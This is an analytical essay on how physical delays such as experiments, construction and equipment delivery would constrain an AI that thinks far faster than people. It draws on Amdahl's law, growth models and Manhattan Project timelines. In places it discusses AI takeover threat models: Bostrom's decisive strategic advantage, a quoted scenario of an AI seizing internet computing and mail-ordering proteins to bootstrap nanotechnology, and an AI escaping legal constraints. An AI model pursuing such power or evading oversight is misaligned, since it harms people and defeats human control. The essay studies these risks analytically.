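# Physical delays between fast AI thinking and material power

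## What does it mean for a fast mind to wait on the physical world?

An AI system may come to think much faster than people do, but physical processes will still take their usual time. Suppose an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a person and orders a factory that takes six months to build. In those six months, the AI could do as much thinking as a person could in 500 years. It could redesign the factory's products thousands of times, but it would still have to wait for the factory to be built. How much material power such an AI could gain, and how soon, depends on delays like this. Some writers expect them to keep a fast AI near the ordinary pace of industry, while others expect it to find ways around most of them.

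Wall-clock time is time as the outside world measures it, which is six months in the example. Subjective time is wall-clock time multiplied by the speed-up, which gives 500 years. A subjective year means as much thinking as a person does in a year, and the argument does not require the AI to be conscious. At a speed-up of 1,000, the AI does eleven months of thinking in an eight-hour night and five and a half years of thinking in a weekend.

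The factor of 1,000 is an assumption. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what powerful AI could achieve, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumed AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this was roughly the speed of AI systems at the time, which read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps 20. If AI is 10 to 100 times faster than people, the factory takes 5 to 50 subjective years. Some models are now faster. By mid-2026, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* produced 939 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of a word). People speak two or three words a second.

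Whether any of this counts as fast thinking is open to dispute. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, puts the brain's computing capacity at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A leading language model of that time needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations for each token, so a brain had the raw capacity to run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The post concludes that the models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It is right that a chip's clock speed doesn't show how fast a model thinks, but it compares raw capacities, and no person writes a thousand words a second. For the question of waiting, the relevant measure is the time taken to finish a piece of work, and by that measure models are faster than people. The gap may also widen a good deal. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs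 Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), lists ten ways to cut the time a model takes over a task, from terser internal reasoning to chips with the model wired into them. He guesses that together they could cut the time for one programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

### Faster minds and more minds

Latency is the wait between starting something and getting its result. Throughput is how much gets done per unit of time, however long each item takes. A laboratory that grows one cell culture for a week gets one result a week. With 500 incubators it gets 500 results a week, but the first still arrives after seven days. Spending more money usually increases throughput easily but reduces latency only with difficulty.

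Speeding up a mind helps with more kinds of thinking than copying it does. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would, because the search is hard to divide. Copies help with work that splits into independent parts, though they lose some time communicating. A faster mind does every kind of thinking sooner, including long chains in which each step depends on the one before.

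Hardware tests also measure a single agent's speed separately from a machine's combined output. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single agent ran at 848 tokens per second on a large Nvidia machine, up from 596 about a month earlier. The figure leaves out the machine's combined output across all sessions, which is what matters to someone who wants to run many copies. Amodei assumes millions of copies, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

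A faster mind finishes the drawings sooner, and more copies can supervise more building sites, but neither shortens the six months from groundbreaking to first output, because that time depends on what happens at the site.

### Why the length of the wait matters

Much of the interest in these delays comes from worry about power. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough for a single AI project to gain "complete world domination". An AI that killed a large part of humanity and died in the process would not meet that standard, so a world where nobody can gain such an advantage is not necessarily safe.

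A project's lead over its rivals is measured in calendar time. Suppose a project is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, and its route to power depends on the six-month factory. Halfway through construction, the competitor will have an AI as good as the one that ordered the factory. Unless the leader has used those three months to pull further ahead in some other way, both projects will then have fast minds, and the factory will not yet have produced anything. Governments will also have six months to notice the site and act. If the route to power needs only things that already exist, such as computers, hired laboratories and other people's machines, the wait may shrink to days, and then a three-month lead is very large.

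Bostrom himself treated speed as one of several forms that superintelligence could take. His speed superintelligence is a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, by which he meant several orders of magnitude. His best-known illustration, which Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a friend who drops a teacup in front of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. The cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, long enough for the fast mind to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, which comes to an hour and a quarter, so the nap would have to be short.)

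Bostrom argued that a mind to which matter seems so sluggish would prefer digital work. For physical tasks, it might use very small manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. At a speed-up of 1,000, even a light-speed signal to the far side of the Earth takes more than a subjective minute to arrive, so Bostrom expected fast minds that work closely together to settle in the same building. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same effect for a whole society of accelerating AIs, which may notice no change except that the physical world has slowed down tremendously.

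### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought a fast mind might achieve little in its centuries of thinking. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he attacked "thinkism", his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, and wrote that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was responding to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, an organisation that expected such an AI to transform the world quickly. In that scenario, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold a few hours later. It then emails orders for custom proteins to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

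He wrote that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. His clearest example comes from physics, where he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation does not remove this delay in his view, since people must still check the simulated cell against a real one, whose processes run at their usual speed.

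Kelly had no doubt, though, that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, and he hoped that it would do so significantly. The scenario he mocked also includes a two-day wait for the courier, which is more than five subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000. Both sides therefore accept that the fast mind must wait, but they disagree about whether the wait is a matter of days or of "many generations of experiments". Kelly's argument is strong against an overnight transformation, but it is little help in deciding between five years and fifty.

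*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, challenges his assumption that science already goes about as fast as its experiments allow. It collects cases in which people had everything they needed and still failed to put it together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded public flight came in 1783. Amodei's more recent example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking could have saved most of that time. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea much further in a 2008 story, which Rational Animations adapted for the screen as *That Alien Message* (2024). In the story, humanity plays the part of the superintelligence and learns an enormous amount from a slow trickle of bits sent by an alien civilisation.

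These cases show that some discoveries could have been made earlier without new instruments. They do not show how common this was, because missed chances are easier to find in hindsight than discoveries that really did have to wait for an instrument. *Think Twice* partly acknowledges this in the case of vaccination, where it says the missing piece may have been the discovery of cells in 1665, which required a microscope.

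### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei's essay proposes measuring the value of intelligence the way economists measure the value of labour or capital, by its marginal returns. These are how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. Another pilot, for example, adds nothing to an air force with no spare planes. Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, over what period, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. Because the answers differ by field, he rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He names five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful.

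| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals live at a fixed speed, so experiments on them take a certain time | New methods could show in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | AI could help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
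| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another | He names no way round it |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | Better trial procedures, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | They do not loosen |

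Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first. Over time, he argues, greater intelligence makes it possible to work around them, though some never disappear entirely. Human decisions can account for much of a delay. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, but Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. His fourth factor also assumes an AI that respects laws and avoids harm. An AI that did not would escape some of those constraints but would still have to wait for biological processes in cells.

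From this he forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed do the thinking of at least tens of millions of people, but he expects the field to move only about ten times faster. This is largely because experiments take time, and researchers must repeat them some irreducible number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because much of the work can run in parallel, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He says these are guesses, and he does not measure the irreducible number of experiments for any project.

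*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a larger figure by a different method. It uses a standard growth formula in which the rate of technological progress equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at once, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, research effort growing at 4% a year yields progress of 1.25% a year. The formula gives more than 300 years of ordinary progress in a decade under what the paper calls a conservative assumption about AI research effort. The paper predicts that even fields that depend on physical experiments will advance dramatically, through better theory and because investors would have strong reasons to pay for more experiments.

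But the formula has no separate term for how long an experiment takes. It describes historical growth in which the numbers of researchers and laboratories rose more or less together, so it is likely to be least reliable when the number of thinkers suddenly rises while the number of laboratories stays the same.

### The two quantities to estimate

What remains is to put numbers on two things, and the first is the length of the wait in wall-clock time. A rough version needs only three quantities. Suppose a project must go through *n* rounds of experiments, a round being a batch run at the same time whose results decide the next batch. Each round takes a time *t*. Then comes a construction lag *L*, the time from committing resources to a factory to its first useful output. If building cannot start until the last results are in, the wait is at least

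*n* × *t* + *L*.

Ten rounds of three weeks each plus a 26-week build take 56 weeks. Infinitely fast thinking between rounds would not shorten this. Wiser thinking might, because a mind that learned enough from three rounds would finish in 35 weeks. Kelly's objection is strongest where the number of rounds (*n*) and the time per round (*t*) are both large and hard to reduce. His critics mostly dispute *n*. Amodei expects *n*, *t* and the build time to shrink over the years, at rates he can only guess.

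What each side can do during the wait also matters. For the fast mind, 500 subjective years spent on the same data are worth far less than 500 years of ordinary science, because no new results come in. It can still write software, make plans, bargain with people and run existing machines, where speed can give it an immediate advantage. Gwern mentions a robotic hand with a high-speed camera that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's throw in time to beat it. Rivals and defenders have the same 35 or 56 weeks to inspect the site, hold back deliveries or use their own fast AIs. How much this time helps them depends on whether they notice the construction and whether the AI needed the factory at all.

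## How much faster does a project go if only the thinking speeds up?

Suppose a project takes a year, half of it thinking and half waiting for builders, deliveries and test results. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to six months. Amdahl's law is the general formula for the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster.

To derive it, call the project's old length 1 and let *p* be the share of that time that goes on thinking. The other steps take 1 − *p*. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s*, while the other steps take as long as before. The new length is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the speed-up *S* is the old length divided by the new one:

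*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Thinking share (*p*) | Thought 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The last column is 1/(1 − *p*), the largest overall speed-up that faster thinking can achieve. A project that is half thinking comes close to this limit when thinking speeds up tenfold, so it hardly matters whether the AI thinks 10 times faster than people or 1,000 times, but it matters a great deal for a project that is 99% thinking. The overall speed-up of such a project also depends heavily on the exact share of thinking. When thinking is 1,000 times faster, lowering *p* from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces *S* from 91 to 48, and few people know the thinking share of their own work to within one percentage point.

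The law comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who wanted to defend single fast processors against machines that combine many. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, work that seemed to have to be done in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that any could cut it to a third. He therefore concluded that throughput could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equations, and the formula is a later statement of his reasoning.

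### Gustafson's larger jobs

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three engineering problems in which only 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of about 110 to 200 for such problems, but Gustafson (1988) reported 1,016 to 1,021 in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*.

He explained that people who get a bigger computer rarely run the same problem on it. They use a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. It is therefore more realistic to fix the running time and measure how much more work gets done. If an AI with a speed-up of 1,000 spends half the year thinking and half waiting, it does 0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000 units of work, about 500 times as much as a person would.

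Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are both correct. Amdahl's gives the time needed to finish a fixed job, and Gustafson's gives the amount of work done in a fixed period. If the AI in the example uses the extra thought to design a factory with twice the output, it gains material power without saving any more time.

Gustafson's result also depends on the sequential work staying about the same size as the problem grows. This was true at Sandia, where the sequential work included tasks such as loading the program, but it is often not true of physical projects. A design study that considers ten times as many materials may need ten times as many physical tests. Unless the laboratory can run those tests side by side, the time spent on testing grows with the size of the study.

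Human decisions can also slow a project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats them as the sequential work in Amdahl's law. It assumes that a fixed share of the decisions in any task are novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what its users want, so human effort grows in proportion to the task however capable the AI becomes. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion follows almost directly from assuming a fixed share. The conclusion also does not apply to an AI that pursues its own goals, a case Liang leaves outside the model. Liang treats laboratory work, clinical trials and shipping as a separate, additional delay.

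### Steps that run side by side

Amdahl's formula treats a project as a single line of steps. Most large projects have branches that run at the same time, so speeding up the thinking can save less time than the formula suggests.

| Step | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | The project begins |
| Building | 12 | Design |
| Equipment specification | 2 | The project begins |
| Equipment delivery | 15 | Specification |
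| Commissioning (testing and starting up the plant) | 4 | Building and delivery |

Design and building together take 18 months, while specification and delivery take 17. Commissioning takes 4 months and can't start until both branches are finished, so the plant takes 18 + 4 = 22 months. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, is design, building and commissioning.

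If thinking became almost instant, the team would save six months of design time, but the plant would open only three months earlier. The equipment would still take 15 months to arrive, and nobody can commission the plant without it, so the project would take 15 + 4 = 19 months. Simply subtracting the design time gives 16 months, which is too low because equipment delivery has become part of the critical path.

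Design was 6/22 of the original critical path, or about 27%. With that value of *p*, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of nearly 1.4, but the true figure is 1.16. In general, when *p* is the thinking share of the original critical path, the formula gives an upper limit on the speed-up from faster thinking with an unchanged plan, because another branch may become the longest.

Most of the saving also comes from the first tenfold speed-up in thinking, which brings the plant down to 19.2 months. Raising the speed-up from 10 to 1,000 saves only another six days. After that, the AI would save more time by finding equipment that arrives sooner. Taking three months off the delivery time would bring the project down to 16 months. Building would then be on the critical path again, and finishing any sooner would require shortening both branches.

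### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have a more general version of the same argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as dependent on many tasks, all of them essential. It calls these tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine only in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies.

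If *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of task *i*, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

The formula is easiest to follow at σ = ½, where it becomes

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>3</sub> + …

If *Y*<sub>1</sub> becomes infinite, 1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> falls to zero, but the other terms don't change. Their sum is still above zero, so *Y* is finite. The same is true for every σ below one, because the exponent on each task's output is negative, so an infinite output contributes zero to the sum. If every task but one had infinite output, the total would equal the output of the remaining task.

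Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *c* of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *c*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

At σ = ½ this limit is 1/(1 − *c*), which is Amdahl's ceiling with shares of cost in place of shares of time. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which lowers the limit further. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so at that value making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. They put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

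These results depend heavily on σ. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which adopts 0.61 and considers a range from 0 to 0.83. Infinitely productive cognitive work adds 89% to output at 0.61 and multiplies it by seven at 0.83. Jones's more recent work is consistent with a lower σ. In an article from summer 2026, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), replacing half of all economic inputs raises output by 19%, which matches the formula's result at σ = 0.2.

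Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low value comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that the share would have risen. They also cite estimates of how well machines substitute for workers, most of which are below one.

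Neither kind of evidence shows how well thinking can replace experiments, which is the trade-off a fast mind would face. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes closer, using data from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well researchers' work substitutes for the computing power their experiments need. In the main estimate, the two are strong substitutes. An alternative estimate, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, puts σ near zero. Since the same data can support both answers, σ = 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for research but far from a measured value.

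The static calculation also counts displaced workers as idle. If AI took over all cognitive work, some of the people who now do it could retrain as electricians or laboratory technicians, making labor for the remaining tasks less scarce. The gain would then exceed the formula's result, though retraining would take time.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate growth over time, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They measured this using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, and call the measurement "heroic". For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 tasks that people could in principle do and that were essential both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about ten years, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates.

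By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, they took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

Their two calibrations extend these two records into the future. In both, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can have infinite income. The model simply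 has no limit on energy or materials.)

The slow future is closer to the explosive one than those dates suggest. Whether growth keeps accelerating without limit depends on how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, a rough formula from Jones and Tonetti puts the threshold at an automation rate of about 1.75% a year. Their measured rate is 1.7%. An economy just over the threshold would still take a very long time to explode, so the near-term forecast would barely change. But the far future in this model depends on which side of the threshold the economy is on, and the gap between the measured rate and the threshold is much smaller than the likely error in a chatbot's estimates of when firms automated their tasks.

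When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate as a check, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people fell to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, explosive growth arrives after a 75-year delay and income becomes infinite in about two centuries if machines take over every task. In the March draft of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth in the fast scenario reached just under 10% by 2040. By May, that figure had risen to 13%.

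### Are the last tasks really so slow?

The slow tasks in the model are slow because people do them. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The model could therefore overstate how much the need for human labor constrains fast AI. It also leaves out physical delays, such as waiting for concrete to cure or cells to grow.

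A 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor disputes the first of these constraints. It argues that Jones and Tonetti project a long tail of hard-to-automate tasks from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI had much effect on the economy. Earlier machines each took over a few tasks, but a robot that can learn any job would take over most of the remaining ones together. The blogger expects such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, σ would no longer measure how much human labour limits output, and the remaining weak links would be things like energy.

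This argument identifies the right weakness in the model, but its timetable rests on an extrapolation. The author expects physical work to follow the same pattern as the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. *Efficiency vs Capability* quotes METR's figure of a doubling every 131 days since 2023. But those tasks are done on computers, where a failed attempt does little harm and the next can begin at once, whereas a robot learning to wire buildings can work only as fast as its motors allow.

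*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises a more general objection. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. The post also objects that the model has no separate process by which AI improves AI. Its author concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

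Some models do point towards faster completion. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by accumulating data, and automation continues until it is complete, even when tasks are poor substitutes. It doesn't stall because productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with productivity at those already automated. This is a long-run result and doesn't include a date. *Workflows and Automation* suggests why past data might mislead. Workers often keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little, while automating the rest adds much more. If this is common, the gains recorded during a long period of partial automation will understate the gains from automating the last tasks.

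A simpler objection, where power is concerned, is that a group that wants factories and machines does not need to automate unrelated work such as running kindergartens. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* argues that automating a small set of activities might be enough, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing. This narrow part of the economy could then grow very fast while national output grew slowly. The post acknowledges that it does not explain how such a system would avoid waiting for experiments to finish. Weak links may also matter less to someone who wants to do harm, because a saboteur needs to break only one. Jones points out in an essay with the same title as his slides that damage to a single link can do great harm.

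### Redesigning the project

Amdahl's law takes the slow share as given. A fast mind could spend some of its subjective centuries looking for a plan with less waiting in it. If a new plan makes the slow steps *r* times shorter, the speed-up becomes

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*).

If a project is half thinking and half waiting, making the thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project about twice as fast. If the AI also finds a plan that needs only a quarter as much waiting, the project goes about eight times as fast. No increase in thinking speed could achieve that under the old plan, although faster thinking may be what allowed the AI to find the new one.

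Computing shows why it is unwise to treat one period's slow share of the work as a constant. Amdahl thought real programs probably spent about 25% of their work on data management, with another 10% of operations forced to run in sequence. The Sandia problems had less than 1% sequential work, though part of the difference came from choosing larger problems. Amdahl half expected this, and noted that designers had overcome each earlier bottleneck even though nobody could foresee how. However, nobody can change a cell's life cycle in an afternoon, the way programmers can rewrite a program.

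The evidence from laboratories is mixed. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports of faster research and concluded that future AI might speed up cognitive tasks by as much as 100 times and physical tasks by 25 times. With both speed-ups, a project that was half thinking and half physical work would go 40 times faster. If only the thinking sped up, it would go about twice as fast.

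Some of the evidence for large physical speed-ups shows gains in throughput rather than latency. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than a person who takes half a day over each. But it handled 16 samples at once. If it ran around the clock, each experiment still took about four and a half hours, so a chemist who needed one result before choosing the next experiment would have gained little. A materials laboratory did reduce latency, cutting the time for sintering (heating a powder to bond it into a solid) from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

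A protein-engineering project in the same review suggests that much of a physical delay can come from poor organisation. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks, but the project did not demonstrate either. A drug company reported a larger gain, reaching a candidate drug ready for preclinical work in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. If the comparison is fair, at least 70% of the usual time was not a fixed biological wait. However, the eight senior biomedical researchers consulted by Hebenstreit and colleagues doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. They found large gains in writing and publishing papers more plausible.

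Redesign can also remove the waits that occur when work passes between people and machines. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can regroup. If AI performs several consecutive steps, nobody has to take over between them. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because avoiding the handoffs outweighs the loss in quality. A small improvement in AI can then produce a sudden large gain, which an estimate based on the old division of labour would not include.

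### Evidence that would decide between them

Faster thinking alone cannot finish the plant in under 19 months if the plan stays the same. If AI-run projects of a familiar kind regularly beat the minimum time their old plans allowed, then the AI is shrinking the slow share, and forecasts that use a fixed value of *p* will be too cautious. If they approach that minimum and stay there, Amdahl's law is the right model to use. This comparison would require dated records of each step. It would also have to separate the effects of better plans from those of bigger budgets, since money alone can shorten some waits.

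People still did 19% of the economy's tasks in 2023. At the past rate of decline, 1.7% a year, that share would still be about 17% in 2030, whereas Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at most of those tasks by around then. It should therefore be clear well before 2040 which forecast is closer, and hiring on building sites and in laboratories should show this sooner than national growth figures. Prices would also help to show whether thought can substitute for slow physical work. If it is a poor substitute, faster thinking should raise the price of whatever projects are waiting for, such as laboratory time or an early delivery slot for equipment. If those prices stay flat while projects multiply, fast AIs have found ways to need less of those things.

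## How fast has industry been built when speed mattered most?

The fastest large industrial projects on record took between four months and about a year and a half from the start of work to first output. Some were wartime emergencies with almost unlimited money, and the most recent were built by companies racing each other to train AI models. They show how quickly industry can be built when someone is willing to pay for speed. People planned all of them at ordinary human speed, so what held each project up gives some idea of how much sooner a faster mind could have finished it.

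### Single sites

| Site | Work began | Milestone | Time taken | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, Hanford | June 1943 | First chain reaction, September 1944 | Nearly 16 months | An experimental reactor producing a few watts |
| Y-12 enrichment plant, Oak Ridge | February 1943 | First 200 grams of partly enriched uranium, February 1944 | 12 months | Laboratory equipment |
| K-25 enrichment plant, Oak Ridge | Autumn 1943 | Full operation, spring 1945 | About 18 months | A sound theory, but no working filter |
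| Willow Run bomber plant | Early 1941 | First complete bomber, September 1942 | About a year and a half | Another company's bomber design |
| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | January 2019 | Trial cars, by October 2019 | 8 to 10 months | A car already in production in California |
| Colossus data centre, Memphis | 2024 | AI training | 122 days | An empty factory and a supply of chips |

These times depend on which start and end points are used. The US Department of Energy (2020) gives 11 months for the B Reactor, the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. That fits the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*, which dates the start of construction to October 1943, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* dates it to 7 June. Either way, the build time excludes the time between choosing the site and starting work, and the time between the first chain reaction and the first usable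 plutonium. The bomb designers at Los Alamos received their first plutonium from Hanford in early 1945, about two years after the army chose the site.

The Hanford reactor was part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. According to *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history from the Department of Energy, the project's managers saved time by fixing factory designs before the research was finished, knowing that later findings would force changes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave one group of scientists a week to choose a reactor design because he thought even a wrong decision was better than none. The group planned a helium-cooled reactor, but less than five months later DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the plant, switched to a water-cooled design.

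After that, assembly in a fixed order took much of the time. Work on the reactor itself began in February 1944, and the base and shield took until mid-May. Workers needed another month to install the graphite core and top shield, then two more to fit the wiring and pipes. Faster thinking could have started this sequence earlier, but it could have shortened it only by finding a different way to build the reactor. With those six months unchanged, the project would have gone less than three times as fast even if everything else had taken no time.

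A bomb also required separation plants to extract the plutonium, and unfinished design work did contribute to their delay. In summer 1943, DuPont lacked both workers and final blueprints, so it stopped work on the separation plants to concentrate on the reactor. It finished the first two by December 1944, up to three months after the reactor started. Faster drafting would have helped, provided DuPont could also have found the workers.

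The reactor shut itself down soon after starting because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing too many neutrons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. DuPont had installed many extra fuel tubes, despite complaints from some scientists that the company was too cautious, and using them solved the problem. A very good physicist might have predicted the problem, but the extra tubes worked without anyone having to predict it. Hanford's managers also saved time by putting off chemical waste treatment until after the war. The clean-up is still going on more than seven decades later, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*.

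**Oak Ridge.** A uranium bomb needed a different set of plants, to separate the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Groves did not know which method would work, so he built two at once. Y-12 separated the atoms with magnets, while K-25 pushed a uranium gas through a porous barrier. Neither had a pilot plant. Builders broke ground at Y-12 on 18 February 1943, a month before the design was final, and were soon working faster than engineers could produce blueprints. The magnets needed so much copper that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

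Groves had demanded that the first Y-12 unit be running by 1 July. When operators tried to run it that autumn, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut it down in December. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Faster thinking would have ended the blueprint shortage and might have avoided some redesigns, but rust in the oil would have been harder to foresee. Hanford's builders had the advantage of a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, which showed them that the chemical process they used to separate the plutonium was unsuitable for the next stage, concentrating it.

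K-25 was in worse trouble, because nobody could make a good enough barrier. Help came from a third method, thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing for the navy. Advisers to the bomb project had considered it in 1942 and concluded that it would take too long. A review in early 1943 recommended expanding the work but rejected it as a replacement for gaseous diffusion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, did not suggest using it to enrich uranium slightly and feeding the product into Y-12 until April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant, called S-50, that would run on steam from K-25's power station. It was to have 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant. The contractor was still finishing it that winter.

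This is the strongest case in the Manhattan Project for the value of better thinking. A well-informed planner could have suggested the combination much earlier, but Groves had known little about Abelson's progress, partly because President Roosevelt had kept the navy out of the bomb programme. The three plants together produced just enough uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb, 1942-1944*. Planning alone brought another gain that winter, when Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols worked out a schedule for passing uranium between the plants. Atomic Archive credits the schedule with maximising their output.

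Building several plants at once was expensive. K-25 eventually produced more enriched uranium at lower cost, which led Y-12 to shut down many of its machines and cut over 20,000 jobs by the end of 1946, according to the National Park Service. But Groves valued time more than money, and waiting to find out which method was best would have delayed the work.

Ford's **Willow Run** bomber plant near Detroit started slowly even though it was building an existing aircraft, the B-24. Ford joined the B-24 programme in early 1941, at first to make only parts, and completed the plant in 1942. The first complete bomber came off the line that September. Output peaked at 428 aircraft a month in April 1944, about three years after Ford joined the programme.

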